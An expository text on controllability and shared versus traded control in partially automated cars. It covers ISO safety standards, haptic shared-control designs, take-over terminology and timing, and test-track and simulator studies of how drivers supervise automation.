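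Predictability preserves the original idea, since it still concerns people averting harm. Transferability is useful evidence about a fallback, but it fits badly into a rating that determines the ASIL, because the ASIL is meant to set how reliable the fallback must be. If a good fallback also lowered the ASIL, the manufacturer would be taking credit for the fallback before establishing what standard it had to meet.

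### Hazards without a fault

The controllability rating in ISO 26262 would not have applied to the crossing truck at Williston, because Autopilot was not malfunctioning. The standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance, even when the result is uncontrollable.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, which it calls *safety of the intended functionality*. It began as a specification in 2019, three years after the crash, and became a full standard in 2022. Analysts look for weaknesses in what the system can perceive or decide, and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that make those weaknesses dangerous. At Williston, the weakness was Autopilot's poor recognition of crossing vehicles, and the triggering condition was a semitrailer across the road. ISO 21448 also requires an analysis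 of reasonably foreseeable misuse (ISO, 2022), which would cover hands-free driving on a road that the manual excluded. The manufacturer must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, for example as a rate of incidents per hour, and modify the system if the risk exceeds that level.

ISO 21448 closes the largest gap in ISO 26262 but does less for controllability. According to Monkhouse, it proposes the same risk ratings as ISO 26262, so analysts still have to judge whether a driver would cope. They also have to imagine the triggering conditions in advance, and the possible combinations of road, weather, traffic and driver multiply quickly. Classing driver inattention as "misuse" treats it as an exception, when it may be a normal reaction to a system that steers well for half an hour at a time.

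### Monkhouse's analysis of shared control

Monkhouse starts from the division of work between driver and machine, which can be dangerous even when both behave as the designers expected. Her *Enhanced Vehicle Control Model* combines an industry diagram of a driver controlling a car with Michon's three levels and a model of machine perception. A person or a machine can do the work at each level. In the model, an agent also compares what it expects with what it perceives. If the two differ too much, attention moves to a higher level, as when a driver who has been steering without thinking notices that the car is not responding as usual.

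The model supports a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that are unsafe in a particular context, whether or not any part has failed. Analysts first list the possible losses and hazards, and write down which driving skills the system must supply and which the driver must supply. They then draw the resulting control structure and ask when giving, withholding or mistiming each command would be dangerous. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. Monkhouse adds two types of scenario to this last step to cover causes that arise from sharing control. The findings become part of a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

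NHTSA's lane-centring study shows why this kind of analysis is useful, although it used ordinary STPA and not Monkhouse's version. Its analysts also used an older method, in which they considered what happens if each function of the system fails, does too much or does too little. Only STPA produced a separate hazard in which neither the driver nor the system is steering, which the analysts then merged into a broader one about bad transitions of control. One of their examples involves a safeguard that the study assumes a Level 2 system has. The system switches off when it detects that the driver is not engaged, which could leave nobody steering.

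Monkhouse tried her method on driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation. She also tried it on a highly automated vehicle with engineers from the British company Oxbotica. She presents the results as a proof of concept and says that engineers still need to test the method in product development. The method finds hazards that a component-by-component analysis can miss, but it doesn't provide a new percentage to replace the ones behind C1 and C2. She argues that the industry should re-evaluate the risk model and define controllability precisely.

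ISO may have the opportunity in a revision of Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the controllability rating. ISO's catalogue lists the 2018 edition as "to be revised", with dates of July 2024 and April 2025 for that stage.

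## Sharing control and handing it over

Monkhouse uses "shared control" for any division of the driving between a person and a machine. Many researchers use it more narrowly, following a distinction that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew in 1978. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times. In the Williston car, the driver and Autosteer traded control of the steering, because only one of them steered at any moment.

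De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, say that shared control requires a human and a machine to interact continuously on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning is not shared control by this definition, because only the driver acts on it. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft is not shared control either, because no pilot could fly them without it.

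The distinction between sharing and trading control applies separately to steering and speed. A driver using assisted steering and adaptive cruise control may share the steering with the car while trading control of the speed. Automatic emergency braking also counts as trading, even though the driver never agrees to hand over the brakes.

### Two torques on one wheel

In *haptic shared control*, a motor applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, and the steering wheel stays mechanically linked to the road wheels. The lane-keeping assistance in many cars is a basic version of this.

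Suppose the software drives the motor like a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards a target angle θₘ. The driver's arms act like another spring, pulling towards the angle the driver wants, θ_d. If θ is the actual angle, the two torques are

$$T_m = k_m(\theta_m - \theta), \qquad T_d = k_d(\theta_d - \theta)$$

where each k is a stiffness. Ignoring resistance from the tyres, the wheel settles where the torques add up to zero:

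$$\theta = \frac{k_m\theta_m + k_d\theta_d}{k_m + k_d}$$

This is a weighted average, in which the stiffer side counts for more.

For example, the software may plan a path close to a parked car with the steering wheel straight, so θₘ is 0, while the driver aims for 10 degrees to the left to leave more room. If kₘ is 0.2 newton-metres per degree and the driver's relaxed arms have a stiffness of 0.1, the wheel settles at 3.3 degrees. With a firm grip, which raises the driver's stiffness to 0.6, it settles at 7.5 degrees, and the driver and the motor push against each other with 1.5 newton-metres. If the software then yields by reducing kₘ to 0.05, the wheel moves to 9.2 degrees and the opposing torque falls to about 0.5 newton-metres. If the driver yields instead by letting go, the wheel returns to straight ahead.

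In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) represent the same idea with switches and weights. The driver and the automation each have a switch for steering and another for speed. If only one steering switch is on, control of the steering is traded. If both are on, it is shared, and the weights determine how much the driver and the automation each contribute. The SAE levels cannot represent shared control, because they assign each part of the driving task to one or the other.

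Averaging the driver's and the software's targets works well when they are close together, but it can be disastrous when they are not. If the software steers 10 degrees right around an obstacle and an equally stiff driver steers 10 degrees left, the car goes straight into the obstacle. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues therefore add *arbitration*, a structured negotiation meant to produce one unambiguous decision in time. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues compare arbitration to a fast negotiation rather than a switch that picks the human's plan or the machine's.

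### H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire

H-Mode is a design modelled on a rider and a horse. The prototype that Baltzer and colleagues describe has three modes. In *tight rein*, the driver does most of the driving and the car assists. In *loose rein*, the car does most of the driving, but the driver keeps a light hold and can intervene quickly. In *secured rein*, which is available only on suitable roads, the driver lets go and may attend to something else for a while.

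Sensors measure how firmly the driver holds the steering wheel or sidestick. Once the driver has enabled this function, a tighter grip moves the car towards tight rein and a looser one moves it the other way. The thresholds for tightening and loosening differ, so small changes of grip do not flip the mode back and forth. If the driver presses the tight-rein button with both hands off the wheel, the system warns the driver and holds back the change, since otherwise nobody might be steering. A module called the coupling valve merges the driver's commands and the automation's into a single command for the vehicle.

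Conduct-by-Wire lets the driver command manoeuvres instead of steering angles. In *How to conduct a car?*, Kauer, Schreiber and Bruder (2010) work through an example in which the driver commands "Lane Change right" and the car does the steering. *Vorreiter* (2020) combines features of both designs. The driver starts a manoeuvre with a steering-wheel gesture inspired by horse riding, and the car carries it out.

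Conduct-by-Wire and H-Mode differ in the level of the driving task at which people and machines cooperate. According to *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014), they cooperate mainly on the guidance level in Conduct-by-Wire, and on both the guidance and control levels in H-Mode. The guidance and control levels correspond to Michon's tactical and operational levels, respectively.

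By the strict definition, steering in Conduct-by-Wire is traded, even though the driver and the car cooperate throughout the trip. Altendorf and colleagues allow for this by treating shared control as the "sharp end" of cooperation, where both parties act directly on the vehicle's motion. When the two disagree, an H-Mode driver can feel it in the wheel, while a Conduct-by-Wire driver has to notice it on a display or in the way the car moves.

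### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Frank Flemisch, one of the engineers behind H-Mode, and his colleagues proposed four notions for checking whether a division of work makes sense:

- *Ability* is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time.
- *Authority* is what an actor is allowed to do. It covers both performing a task and changing who performs it.
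- *Control* is influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling party prefers.
- *Responsibility* is a duty that someone assigns to an actor beforehand, and for which the actor may have to answer afterwards.

Control requires ability, and an actor needs authority to exercise it legitimately. The scheme also demands consistency, which comes down to

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

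People should be allowed to do only what they are able to do, and held responsible only for what they were allowed to do. The worst violation of these principles would be to hold the person in the car fully responsible while the car does all the driving.

Suppose a fault in a Level 2 system turns the wheels so sharply that the car leaves its lane in half a second. The driver is responsible for supervising the system and has full authority to overrule it, but even an attentive driver has too little time to do so. The driver's responsibility exceeds their ability, so either the designers have to limit the fault or the manufacturer has to take responsibility for it.

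A harder case is a driver who is looking at a phone when lane centring fails, and who may again be unable to respond. If responsibility depended only on the ability to respond at that moment, drivers could escape it by looking away. Because responsibility is assigned beforehand, it seems better to ask whether the driver could have kept watching the road. That question is about behaviour and cannot be answered from the scheme.

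A machine can have the ability to act but not the authority. For example, a driver might fall asleep while steering manually, letting the car drift towards oncoming traffic. The car could stop safely, but its designers have allowed it only to sound an alarm. Under the scheme, the sleeping driver is a problem because he has responsibility without ability, but the car's limited authority is acceptable because the rule allows authority to be less than ability. Flemisch and his colleagues mention a tendency for authority to match ability, but they don't require it.

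HAVEit, a European research project, gave its vehicles authority to take over in some emergencies. The driver could still override the vehicle, even when too slow to do so usefully. The engineers accepted this inconsistency because of the law at the time. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, report that design guidelines commonly agree that the human should have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan object that human capabilities are limited, so whether the human should have final authority depends on the context.

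Inagaki and Sheridan have the better argument about the sleeping driver, since a driver who is asleep cannot use their authority to protect anyone. But a car may also misclassify an alert driver as asleep, and that driver needs to be able to override it. Lu and colleagues suggest that automation should act without consent only when a person would otherwise get hurt. In their example of a driver having a heart attack, the car should take over if it can reliably detect the emergency.

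In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later related the four notions to autonomy, accountability and meaningful human control.

### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter and colleagues debated shared and traded control in front of their students for about ten years, and their paper is written as a debate. De Winter opens it with six pitfalls of automation, which researchers have mostly studied under traded control.

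| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation or mode awareness | The driver misses what is happening on the road, or does not know which functions are on | Drivers may not know whether lane keeping is active |
| Deskilling | The driver loses manual skill through lack of practice | In a 1958 experiment, people returning to a tracking task after one or two years needed about 15 minutes to recover |
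| Unbalanced workload | The driver has very little to do, then suddenly too much | A failure requires the driver to work out what went wrong while taking over |
| Behavioural adaptation | The driver uses up the safety benefit in some other way | Drivers in a simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control |
| Misuse | The driver relies on automation too much | Drivers braked later with fully reliable automation than with automation that worked half the time |
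| Disuse | The driver switches off automation that would help | Some drivers find lane-keeping assistance annoying |

A common worry is that drivers will lose skills as they rely on automation, but few experiments have tested this, and most of the evidence is correlational. Automation can even improve drivers' awareness of the road if they have a reason to keep watching it.

Abbink argues that the pitfalls come from choosing to trade control and that haptic sharing would remedy them. Trading works in airliners, he says, because pilots, unlike drivers, are selected and trained by airlines and usually have more time to react. With haptic steering, drivers can feel what the automation is doing and correct it without switching it off. In one simulator study, drivers kept their lane better with haptic steering than when they steered manually or let go and left the motor to steer. In another, the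 sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic steering stayed on the road, while all those who had been supervising the automation ran off it.

De Winter replies that the benefits are small. On a narrow simulated road, haptic steering reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, and he notes that automation is better than people at this task anyway. Drivers in the same study averaged 113 km/h with haptic steering and 106 km/h without it, so sharing control did not prevent behavioural adaptation. It may not prevent deskilling either, because research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding people's movements can hamper learning. A driver who follows the software's path closely may feel no torque and so not know whether the system is on. If the driver's choice of lane differs from the software's, the driver has to push against the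 wheel and may turn the system off. De Winter also questions the use of horse riding as a model for a safer car, because riding is difficult and dangerous.

De Winter has better evidence on emergencies. In a simulator, researchers compared haptic guidance with traded control, in which the automation took over the steering completely to avoid a pedestrian. From their results, he estimates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Traded control would lead to 10 collisions, strong haptic guidance to 55 and weak haptic guidance to 228. The estimate leaves out the times when a system might swerve with nothing in the way, which a driver holding a connected wheel would have some chance of stopping.

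Abbink excludes emergency systems from the comparison because they act when it is too late for a person to respond, for example 0.8 seconds before impact. De Winter calls this a fallacy that protects the argument by removing the counterexample. But the exclusion follows from the definition of shared control, which covers only tasks that either party could do alone. It also limits Abbink's case for sharing control to ordinary steering, so his case gives no reason to give up automatic emergency braking.

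Only a few studies have directly compared shared and traded control. Petermeijer, who looks for common ground, cites a test-track study in which the same software guided the car closely past a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With haptic steering, they could correct the path but had to push against the wheel. They preferred haptic steering under these conditions. Petermeijer warns, however, that drivers with their hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else.

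He hypothesises that the choice should depend on the complexity of the environment. In his view, trading suits simple surroundings, where the car can request help early or bring itself to a safe stop. The Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system of the time, for example, worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, and could give 10 seconds' notice. He thinks sharing suits moderately complex surroundings, where the automation's limits are harder to predict. He expects drivers to have to steer by themselves in busy city centres.

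Robotaxis already cope with some city streets, so complexity has to mean complexity for the particular automation, not for a human driver. Petermeijer anticipated part of this when he predicted that trading control would become suitable in more conditions. Abbink accepts that trading is best once manufacturers take responsibility while the automation is active. This narrows the dispute to systems such as Autopilot, where the driver remains responsible. For ordinary steering in those systems, Abbink's position is more convincing because the driver cannot count on a warning before the automation fails, although most of the evidence comes from simulators.

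### Who starts a transition

Traded control depends on transitions, which Lu and colleagues define as changes from one driving state to another. A state consists of who is steering, who is managing speed and how closely the driver is monitoring the road. They distinguish transitions of control, which reassign steering or speed, from transitions of monitoring. When a driver supervising Autopilot starts looking at a phone, only the monitoring changes. This happens without the driver pressing a button, and the SAE level stays the same.

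Transitions of control differ in who initiates them, who has the task afterwards, and whether they are optional or made mandatory by a rule or by someone's inability to continue. These distinctions give six types.

| Initiated by | Task passes to | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Turning off cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Taking over after noticing a fault that triggered no warning |
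| Driver | Automation | Optional | Turning on cruise control |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | Handing over the driving because of sudden illness |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | A request to take over at the edge of the design domain |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | Automatic emergency braking |

Transitions that the automation initiates are always mandatory in this scheme, because software follows rules and has no preferences. If the car suggests a transition and the driver accepts, the driver counts as having initiated it. Lu and colleagues consider a transition more dangerous when one party initiates it and the other takes over the task, since the party taking over may not be ready. This is why researchers have concentrated on requests to take over.

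The classification covers only completed transitions, although failed ones can be the most dangerous. For example, if the car stops steering because its software registers that the driver has taken over, but the driver believes the car is still steering, then neither is steering. HAVEit addressed this with the *interlocked transition*, in which the automation withdraws only after clear signs that the driver has taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver does not respond, the car stops safely.

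### Three take-over times for one event

Researchers also disagree about what to call these events. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers published since 2013 and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. An influential 2013 paper by Christian Gold and colleagues used "take-over" for what drivers do when they resume driving after a request. Later papers also used it for the whole transition, including the car's part. Some used "handover" for the car's part, some as a synonym for "take-over", and others for the change from manual to automated driving.

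The meaning of "take-over time" also changed. Suppose a car requests help, and the driver looks up 1.0 second later, grasps the wheel at 1.8 seconds and makes the first clear steering movement at 2.9 seconds. The car would have reached the limit of its system 7.0 seconds after the request. The table applies to this example the definitions from Gold and colleagues, a 2016 SAE report on human-factors terms and a 2020 ISO document on human performance in automated driving, as Maggi and colleagues explain them.

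| Definition | The clock stops when | Take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | The car reaches its system limit | 7.0 s |
| SAE report, 2016 | The driver's hands reach the wheel or feet reach the pedals | 1.8 s |
| ISO document, 2020 | The driver clearly steers, brakes or presses a button to take over | 2.9 s |

The 7.0 seconds is the warning time that the designer or experimenter provided, while the other two figures describe the driver's behaviour. A longer reported take-over time could therefore mean that the drivers were slower or that they had more warning, so averaging such figures across studies would be meaningless. Cao, Zhou and colleagues find a related problem in research on take-over performance at Level 3, where the lack of a standard set of measures makes findings difficult to combine.

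Maggi and colleagues propose using *take-over* for the process in which one party takes on part or all of the driving task, and *handover* for the parallel process in which the other gives it up. The *initiator* requests the transition and the *receiver* gets the request. When a car reaches its limits and asks the driver to take control, the car is the initiator and hands over, while the driver is the receiver and takes over. Because the receiver can refuse or fail to respond, these terms can also describe the unsuccessful transitions that Lu and colleagues leave out. The terms don't show whether a transition is optional, so that still has to be stated separately.

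The new terms also do not specify when a take-over starts and ends. Maggi and colleagues point out that this depends on what researchers measure. In the example, the take-over starts at 1.0 second if looking up counts as part of it, but at 1.8 seconds if only physical contact with the controls counts. The end is even less certain, because researchers would first have to agree how steadily the driver must be driving before the take-over is complete.

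## The driver's attention, readiness and feeling of control

A driver who grasps the wheel 1.8 seconds after a take-over request can start steering, but may not have noticed the lorry in the next lane or understood why the car issued the request. Psychologists who study automated driving therefore treat control partly as a state of the driver, which depends on what they are paying attention to and what they expect to happen next.

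### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe such an unprepared driver as "out of the loop", but for decades some meant a driver who was not steering and others meant one who was not watching the road. A working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan tried to agree on a definition. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defines the driver's state by physical control and monitoring. *Physical control* is a direct link between what the driver senses and how the driver steers, accelerates and brakes. *Monitoring* means following the driving situation, including what the automation is doing, well enough to understand how it will develop.

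| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring the situation |
|---|---|---|
| In physical control | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Not in physical control | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A driver may be thinking about an argument at work as she drives home in a car with no automation. She keeps to her lane but would not notice a van about to pull out. By these definitions she is out of the loop, even though she is the only one steering. This sounds odd to an engineer, because the feedback loop that keeps the car in its lane is working, but the loop that Merat and colleagues have in mind also includes the traffic.

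Another commuter, equally lost in thought, might still be in the loop if he would notice the van. The definitions require the driver to keep up with the situation, but not to make a conscious effort, because experienced drivers can monitor a familiar road more or less automatically.

"Out of the loop" covers two states with different risks. The daydreaming woman still has to steer, which repeatedly prompts her to look at the road. A driver using Autosteer, like the man at Williston, has no such prompt. It therefore helps to state which of the two conditions the driver fails to meet. Merat and colleagues also regard the three states as points on a continuum. For example, a driver who feels the motor's torque through a haptic steering wheel is still partly in the loop for steering.

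Measuring these states is harder than defining them. Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond to an impending collision later or less effectively than they would when driving manually. But it is then circular to explain the late response by saying that the driver was out of the loop. Researchers need separate evidence of monitoring from before the emergency, usually recordings of where drivers look. Gaze is only partial evidence, because a person can look at something without understanding what it is about to do.

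At Level 3, designers take the driver out of the loop on purpose, so a camera only has to check that the person is awake and able to notice a request to take over. Merat and colleagues suspect this may not be enough in practice. They call for studies of whether people can safely go from out of the loop to in the loop without first being on the loop.

### Supervising a machine

A driver on the loop exercises what Thomas Sheridan called *supervisory control*, which means watching a machine perform a task and intervening when needed. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from experience. At Level 2, the driver does all of these, for example by setting a speed and a following distance, watching how well the car drives, and braking when it can't handle a situation.

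Supervising an automated car is a different job from driving, and in some ways a harder one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. One is watching for rare failures, which people do badly. The other is taking over when something abnormal happens, which demands more skill than routine work, though operators get less and less practice.

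Better automation in cars can make each remaining failure more dangerous. Suppose a system needs the driver's help 100 times a year, and the driver, used to helping, misses one. Engineers then reduce the number to ten, but the driver relaxes and misses one in four, so missed failures rise to 2.5 a year. If the engineers reduce the number to two and the driver still misses one in four, missed failures fall to 0.5 a year. The effect is therefore strongest for systems that are good enough to relax the driver but not good enough to do without one. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call this region the "unsafe valley of automation", which begins where drivers have to monitor a system for long periods.

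Supervisors also have less information than drivers. Merat and colleagues cite aviation research from the 1970s and 1980s in which people who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect a change in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than people who had stayed in it. Someone who steers knows what the car should do next because they have just steered it. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (2021) reports that drivers looked further ahead during automation and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. It suggests, as a hypothesis, that both changes occur because automation removes the prediction that comes with steering and leaves people less certain about the car's path.

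### Skills, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour, and the distinction helps to explain what the supervisor may lack. *Skill-based* behaviour, like holding a lane, is practised and runs without conscious attention. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a stored procedure, such as giving way to traffic from the right. *Knowledge-based* behaviour, the slowest of the three, is needed when the situation is unfamiliar and the person has to work out a response from the goal and from similar experiences.

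Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, combined Rasmussen's scheme with the SAE levels. Their baseline was what a newly licensed European driver needs. They took 128 skills from a guide to assessing driving-test candidates and 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on road traffic. They found no standard list of knowledge-based behaviours, so they collected 65, such as handling a skid, from advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of each the person still needs while a system is engaged.

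| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114 to 127 | 250 to 255 | 65 to 81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43 to 114 | 66 to 250 | 34 to 81 |

The last column rises at first because the driver has new problems to solve, such as working out who is doing what and judging when it is safe to attend to something else. Level 2 therefore removes some of the driver's easiest work while adding more of the slowest kind. Heikoop and colleagues point out that automation tends to begin with tasks people already do well, such as holding a speed.

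The ranges at Level 3 are wide because they depend on where the system works. In a system for traffic jams only, the driver needs as much as at Level 2. In one that works almost everywhere, little remains for the driver except preparation, such as checking the tyres and lights. But the person is still the fallback, and a request to take over can require all 128 skills at once, up to 85 more than the person was using a moment before. Heikoop and colleagues consider this mismatch the most serious and conclude that using a person as the fallback "appears to be misplaced".

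The counts are less exact than they look, since checking the oil and merging into traffic each count as one skill. The researchers did not test the framework on drivers. They derived many of the figures by reasoning because there was little research to draw on, and the counts for Levels 4 and 5 are largely speculation. The framework shows which skills go unused during automated driving, but not which ones people lose. The automation in Level 3 cars now on sale works only in narrow conditions, so their owners still do most of their driving by hand and keep in practice. Having to take over suddenly is probably a bigger problem for them than forgotten skills.

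Good design can reduce the amount of reasoning a driver has to do. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) recommends interfaces that let people respond by skill, or by rule where necessary, on the principle that "reflexes are to be preferred over reflection". By contrast, in the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class of the time, a steering-wheel symbol on the display turned grey when lane centring was switched on but not working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as instructed, could easily miss this. Without a warning sound, the first sign of trouble might be the car drifting, and the driver would then have a second or two to work out what had happened before the car left the lane.

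Carsten and Martens also doubt that drivers can use the distinction between Levels 2 and 3. A person who is not monitoring the road at Level 3 cannot know what action a takeover request might call for. They would rather have the car show whether it can currently steer, change lanes or handle a roundabout.

### Eyes on the threat, hands on the wheel

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether it is enough to make drivers look at the road and hold the wheel, as it would be if inattention were the whole problem. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed 76 of those drivers in more detail.

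Each of the 76 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly, while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, because the system could not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. Sixty participants received these instructions in classroom training. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder after five seconds without contact.

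Participants could first see the object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before reaching it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until changing lanes about three seconds before impact. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
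| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Rubbish bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Most had visibly reacted several seconds earlier, for example by changing their expression or sitting up. But about half of those who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked. When asked afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

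Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference to the crash rate or to when they began to steer. But the groups were small, and the margin of error on the difference in crash rates is about 20 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The requirement may also help more with other faults. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which a car drifted out of its lane without warning, and drivers intervened more successfully if the system required hands on the wheel after they ignored attention reminders.

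The trust groups differed strikingly, but drivers reported their trust only after the event. A driver who had just hit an inflatable car had a reason to say they trusted the automation, and one who had steered around it may have decided that they never did. The researchers therefore treat trust as associated with crashing, not as a proven cause. Some evidence from before the event is consistent with the crash results, as about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

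Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the brain constantly predicts what the eyes should see next, and that people act when the prediction fails. An obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car approaches. A driver who expects to have to brake will soon see more growth than predicted, and act. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth, because they expect it to stop at any moment. This fits the timing, since the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. It doesn't explain why more than half of the high-trust drivers still avoided the crash. The researchers suggest that these drivers had kept predicting the movement of the vehicle ahead, while the others were following the scene only in a general way.

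An attention camera or a steering wheel sensor would have detected no problem with many of the drivers who crashed. By Merat and colleagues' definition, these drivers were still not monitoring properly, because they saw the obstacle but misunderstood how the situation would develop. This weakens the hope, raised by the Williston investigation, that cars can keep drivers in control by measuring gaze instead of wheel torque. Gaze is the better measure, but it can't show whether the driver expects the car to act next.

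### How long people need

Take-over experiments usually test the easier case, in which the car alerts the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. On average, people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual message, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. Holding a device or doing a visual task made them slower. Age had no consistent effect.

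These results raise a concern about Level 3, which permits the visual tasks that delay drivers' take-overs. Practice also affects take-overs, but a commuter may go months without a request to take over. The first take-over in an experiment is therefore a better indication of how drivers would respond on the road than the average of several.

Zhang and colleagues also found that individual take-over times vary more when the average is longer. Suppose take-over times follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few responses are very slow, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 2% of people would then need more than 7 seconds. If a distracting task doubled both figures, 29% would. Designers have to provide for these slow drivers, whom an average doesn't reveal. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about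 the studies they combined, and add that the analysis covered how long people took, not how well they then drove.

A short take-over time isn't necessarily a good sign. Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the analysis found people with more time available generally take longer and perform better. Some presumably use the extra seconds to look around before acting, so a driver who takes six seconds when ten are available might have managed in three. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues want future studies to separate people's ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly.

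### From the simulator to the road

A simulator lets researchers stage the same emergency for every participant, with and without automation, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the automation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants supervising a hands-free system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers responded to hazards in advance. The researchers found no consistent delay in when the supervising drivers first looked at the hazard so, as on the Swedish test track, people saw the danger but acted on it late.

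Simulators are less reliable guides to how often people stop paying attention. Nobody can get hurt, and the design of the experiment may encourage distraction. *Adaptive automation* (2018) describes 350-second drives on an empty track, after which participants received a score for their performance on a second task. It acknowledges that they may have attended to that task more than they would in real life. The opposite bias is also possible, since people who know they are being observed may behave unusually well. A test track is more realistic, but the participants in Sweden still knew they were in a study, and there was no other traffic.

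Trials on public roads let researchers observe habits as they form. In one published in 2021, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 drivers for about a month. Drivers with Volvo's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. Carsten and Martens cite earlier research in which drivers spent up to three times as much time on other tasks with adaptive cruise control as without it. They also cite cases of people falling asleep in automated cars on test tracks after researchers had warned them that the system might fail.

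Road studies provide much less evidence about whether drivers cope when they have to intervene urgently. If a system needs urgent intervention once in 50,000 km, a trial in which 20 drivers each cover 2,000 km will probably include one such event at most. The drivers also choose when to switch the system on, typically on easier roads, which makes it hard to compare their behaviour with manual driving. A low crash rate during such a trial can mean that the drivers were ready to intervene or that they never urgently needed to.

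Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence by observing on the road what state drivers are in after months of use, then recreating that state before staging an emergency. This is particularly important for hands-free Level 2 systems, which don't require drivers to hold the wheel and instead use a camera to check where they are looking. Observing drivers on the road can confirm that they obey the camera, but it takes an emergency to show what they expected the car to do.

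Interviews with owners show that drivers also learn how to satisfy the monitoring. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) quotes users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One sometimes forgot "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the system off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot. These drivers were turning the wheel to signal to the software rather than to steer.

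### Eleven driving examiners

Training might correct some of these expectations. Heikoop and colleagues discussed the idea with a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners. Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise the examiners' views. The examiners thought that carmakers were introducing driver assistance improperly, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure buyers understood it. They also considered surprises from the automation a serious problem.

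They disagreed about the remedy. Some doubted that people could learn to supervise these systems at all and thought that, if they could not, the driver should not be responsible. Others preferred drivers to learn by experience, but this does not settle who is responsible while the driver is learning. The group wanted systems that were intuitive, easy and fun to use. It did not want monitoring to be a key part of the driver's job or of future training, because monitoring would take extensive practice and personal qualities that not everyone has.

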